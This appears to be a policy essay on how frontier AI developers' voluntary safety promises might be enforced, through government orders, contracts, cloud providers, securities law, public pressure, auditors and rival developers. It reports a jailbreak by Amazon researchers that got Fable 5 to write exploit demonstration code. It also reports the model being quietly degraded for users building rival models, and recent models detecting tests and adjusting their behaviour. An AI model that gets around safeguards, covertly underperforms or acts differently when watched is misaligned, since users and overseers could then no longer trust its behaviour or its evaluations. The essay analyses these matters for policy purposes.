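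The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

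On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day.

If a model earned a tenth of a company's $20 billion annual revenue, as assumed in the comparison with SB 53's penalties, an 18-day suspension would cost about $99 million, almost a hundred times the SB 53 cap for one violation. Anthropic's actual loss was probably smaller, because the models were new and customers could switch to its older ones. But the suspension took effect the same day, with no court or hearing.

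Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also gave Anthropic's promises some force. The company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release procedures and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments". The commitments are still voluntary in form, but they now resemble the terms of a research grant, because Anthropic could lose something valuable by breaking them. The department itself would decide whether it had done so.

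The episode has serious defects as a way of enforcing safety promises. The government acted on a flaw in the safeguards, not a broken promise, and published no standard that other developers could follow. Anthropic argued that applying the same test to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but if weaker models on sale could do the same things, switching off Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. Farmers in Castellón could learn from a neighbour's fine because they knew what the neighbour had done, whereas developers watching Anthropic in June learned mainly to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department.

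Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. OpenAI had already asked for something similar on the day of the June order, including compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that such a rule would also favour large, well-funded companies.

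### Customers, cloud providers and government buyers

A customer can make a developer's safety framework binding by writing it into a contract, as the World Bank does with its internal policies. For example, a bank buying access to a model could require the developer to follow a named version of its framework, warn the bank before changing it, and refund the bank after a breach. No customer is known to have sued a developer for breaking its safety framework.

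Customers have little reason to ask for a contract clause that binds a developer to its safety promises. A bank, for example, wants the model to protect its data and give accurate answers. Catastrophic misuse would mostly harm strangers, and contract damages normally cover only the buyer's own loss. A stranger who wanted to enforce the clause would have to show that the contract allowed it. A Californian court has yet to settle that question for buyers of Vizio televisions.

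Cloud providers could press AI developers to keep their promises by suspending any that ignored their own frameworks. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion worth of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal that governments use computing providers as intermediaries to secure models, keep records, verify developers' claims and enforce rules. Ansari rated 20 ways of overseeing models in use and judged that 15 already rest on commercial technology in production. However, they work well only when the company running the model cooperates, and he rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

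Cloud providers also have strong reasons to ignore broken promises. A company that cut off its biggest customer would lose billions, and Google and Microsoft build their own models, so suspending a rival would look like an abuse of their position. Fear of antitrust law similarly limited what chemical companies could do to each other.

The US government has used its purchasing power against a developer's safety limit. After Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which bars contractors from using its AI in their work for the US military. The research funders that enforced Indigenous ethics codes wanted researchers to follow them, whereas a buyer that wants fewer restrictions may punish a developer for keeping its word.

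### Suing over false statements

A promise can mislead people, and general laws against deception apply to AI companies. California's suit against OpenAI over its July hacking incident relies partly on this idea. There are four legal routes by which a broken safety promise could lead to a claim.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer | The developer broke a term of the contract | Compensation for the customer's own loss, often capped |
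| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only | A claim likely to mislead consumers on something important to them | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
| California's unfair competition law | Public lawyers, or people who lost money | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Penalties in public suits; refunds or a court order in private ones |
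| Securities Act of 1933, section 11 | People who bought shares sold under the filing | A false or misleading statement of important fact in it | Investors' losses, up to the offering price |

The FTC is the obvious federal enforcer, but it may have little political support. After the September accord, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with AI misuse. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. OpenAI faces a class action over the July attack, but the suit relies on a computer crime statute, so it concerns the break-in and not any promise.

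Investors may have the best claim, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its business accurately, and under section 11 of the Securities Act they do not have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and amended it as its assessment changed of whether it had met its own safety threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In one amendment, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared this with the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

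Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the difference shows how much a threshold depends on its wording. Someone who read only the safety report could have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

Securities law probably encouraged Anthropic to be frank, although nobody outside the company can know what it would have written otherwise. Anthropic could have been sued for underestimating the threshold, while its own safety policy carries no such penalty. Securities law is much better at making companies say what they think than at making them act on it. Anthropic could drop another safety promise and avoid a securities claim by telling investors.

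Risk warnings also protect a company. Anthropic's filing spends 90 pages on risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). An investor who read that would struggle to claim the company had hidden the danger. The Supreme Court also held in 2015 that an honest opinion in such a filing is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it.

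Investors also sue to recover money, so if Anthropic broke a promise and its shares rose because a product came out sooner, its shareholders would have no loss to claim. They could not easily vote for more caution either. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special share.

### Bad publicity and worried staff

Public criticism led Anthropic to change one of its decisions within about a day. When Fable 5 launched, it still answered users it detected developing rival frontier models, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective for that work without telling them. The company disclosed this restriction in the model's safety report and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After the criticism, it agreed to tell users when the restriction applies. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune (2026) that the company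 had "made the wrong tradeoff".

That was an easy case for critics to win, because the people affected were paying customers, Anthropic itself had published the evidence, and the fix cost little. Anthropic did not reverse its decision to drop the promise to pause. That decision affected nobody's daily work, and keeping the promise might have cost billions.

A larger protest came on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the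 physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

There is no record so far that Anthropic changed any policy in response, though little time has passed. Most signatories control nothing that the company needs. They also range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they may agree that Anthropic is inconsistent but disagree about what it should do. The statement could still matter if it discourages investors or recruits.

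Employees are better placed than outside critics to hold a developer to its promises because they know what happens inside the company and can leave it. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's classifiers suggests that staff take public goals seriously, but leaders can still overrule them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders ignored employees' warnings about the security of its models months before the July attack. The public learned of the warnings in late September, too late to help prevent the attack.

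Whistleblower laws usually protect people who disclose a breach of law or a serious danger, so they may give little protection to an employee who reports that a company broke a purely voluntary promise. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the rules it compared, but not in New York's RAISE Act or the Seoul commitments.

### Insurers, auditors and rival companies

The nuclear industry's institute had influence partly because an insurer charged badly run plants more. Reactor owners could not drop their accident insurance, because federal rules require it. No insurer is known to hold a frontier AI developer to its safety framework in this way, and SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, so it could pay for most accidents itself.

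Insurers also need data on past losses to set a price, and there are none for AI catastrophes. A few rich developers could insure each other, as the power companies do, which would give each of them a financial reason to inspect the rest. But insurance would do little to prevent the worst outcomes. A company that would be ruined by a $100 billion disaster would lose no more in a $1 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the extra harm.

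Outside auditing has made more progress. Illinois law already requires audits. The September accord calls for independent assessment, but no agency checks whether it happens. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting evaluators who work inside the company, even though Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally.

METR has already tried a close outside review of Anthropic, using internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. The timing does not prove that METR changed the company's mind, but internal data let METR contradict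 Anthropic's published account in a way that readers of public documents could not.

However, the public could not check METR's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but a company that decides what the public sees still has a lot of control over its reviewer. An auditor also needs someone to act on a bad report. Accountants have influence because companies on American stock exchanges must publish audited accounts, but nobody currently refuses to trade with an AI company because it failed a safety audit.

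Developers could also inspect each other. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models and published what they found. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much can an attacker do with it that existing tools do not already allow?
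- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

On this scale, the technique that Amazon reported in June would presumably score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a severe flaw and for a government to overreact to a minor one. The scale is still a draft, and Anthropic has not said what would happen to a company that ignored a high score.

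Rivalry makes mutual inspection harder for AI companies than it was for nuclear plants. Most power companies sold electricity in different regions, so an inspector from another company had little to gain from giving a plant a bad grade. AI developers compete for the same customers everywhere. Amazon, whose researchers' report led to the June shutdown, sells Anthropic's models but also builds its own. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, but the episode gives developers a reason to keep rival companies' researchers at a distance.

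### Do the older cases apply to AI?

The older cases apply best to promises that are easy to keep and to check. If a developer promises to publish a safety report on the day it releases a model, anyone can compare the report's date with the release date, much as medical editors check the dates of trial registrations. A cloud provider or a large customer could refuse models that arrive without a report. A promise to hold back a dangerous model raises other problems, and none of the older codes solved all of them.

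The people most at risk from AI control nothing that developers need. The Navajo Nation can refuse to give researchers blood samples, but people who might die in an engineered epidemic have nothing comparable to withhold. The public is closer to the position of tribes whose ancestors' remains were already in museums, and those tribes recovered little until Congress acted. Governments can act for the public, as Canada's research funders did for Indigenous communities, but governments also have interests of their own, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

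Most tests also happen in private. A programmer can buy a television and check it for unlicensed code, but nobody can buy an unreleased model. Government testers already take part, which gives AI an advantage over the museums of 1985, when no official knew what was in the storerooms. Their access helps the public only if someone acts on the results. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, accountability requires someone to see what a company does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences. Under the present agreements, CAISI meets the first condition, but the public cannot tell whether anyone meets the other two.

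AI models are harder to monitor than the cattle of Shasta County's ranchers, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A developer could therefore follow its framework honestly, pass every test and still release a dangerous model. Better access for outside testers would not fully solve this, and neither would sanctions for breaking the rules, because the developer would have followed them.

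Rivals can also refuse to join. The GPL avoided this problem because it applied to everyone who distributed the code, and the nuclear industry avoided it because every American company with a reactor belonged to the industry's institute. AI has few leading developers, and only six companies signed the September accord, compared with 26 in the nuclear institute in 2010. Members of a small group should find it easier to watch each other, but a promise to slow down puts each of them at a greater disadvantage if a competitor outside the group does not slow down.

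*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and that five more signed an updated version in July 2025. Chinese regulators also require security assessments before many models reach the public. No American agency has the statutory power to require this. The Chinese assessments mostly concern content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values", and the paper recommends adding tests for catastrophic risks. American and Chinese developers have made similar written promises, but neither group has a way to check whether the other keeps them.

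Control over computing could reach companies that never signed anything, since they all need large numbers of advanced chips. This is the best answer to the problem of rivals, but it is becoming weaker. Existing rules count the computing used in training, and Ansari points out that a developer can get more ability from a smaller model by letting it run longer or make repeated attempts. In his example, this might cut the training needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it outside the big clouds.

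Keeping a promise may also cost far more than it did in most of the older cases. Registering a medical trial requires filling in a form, and publishing a television's source code might cost $50,000 in engineers' time. If a developer waited the full 30 days under the June order before releasing a model that earns $2 billion a year, it would give up about $164 million in sales, or less if government testing overlapped with the company's own. A pause in training could cost much more, because rivals would catch up. The nuclear plants are the most useful comparison because safety was expensive for them too, and they complied under pressure from an insurer, rival executives and a regulator that could close a plant.

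Most of the sanctions in the older cases also came after the harm was done. A company that breaks the GPL can publish the code later, and Arizona State returned the Havasupai's blood after years of misuse. But compensation cannot undo an epidemic, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. A rule against catastrophic harm has to work before a model's release, or at least before the danger spreads. Recombinant DNA research is a better precedent, because scientists adopted safeguards before anyone had been hurt.

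Governments can still intervene after release if the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for every customer on the day it received the government's order. It could not have done that if people had already downloaded the model's weights.
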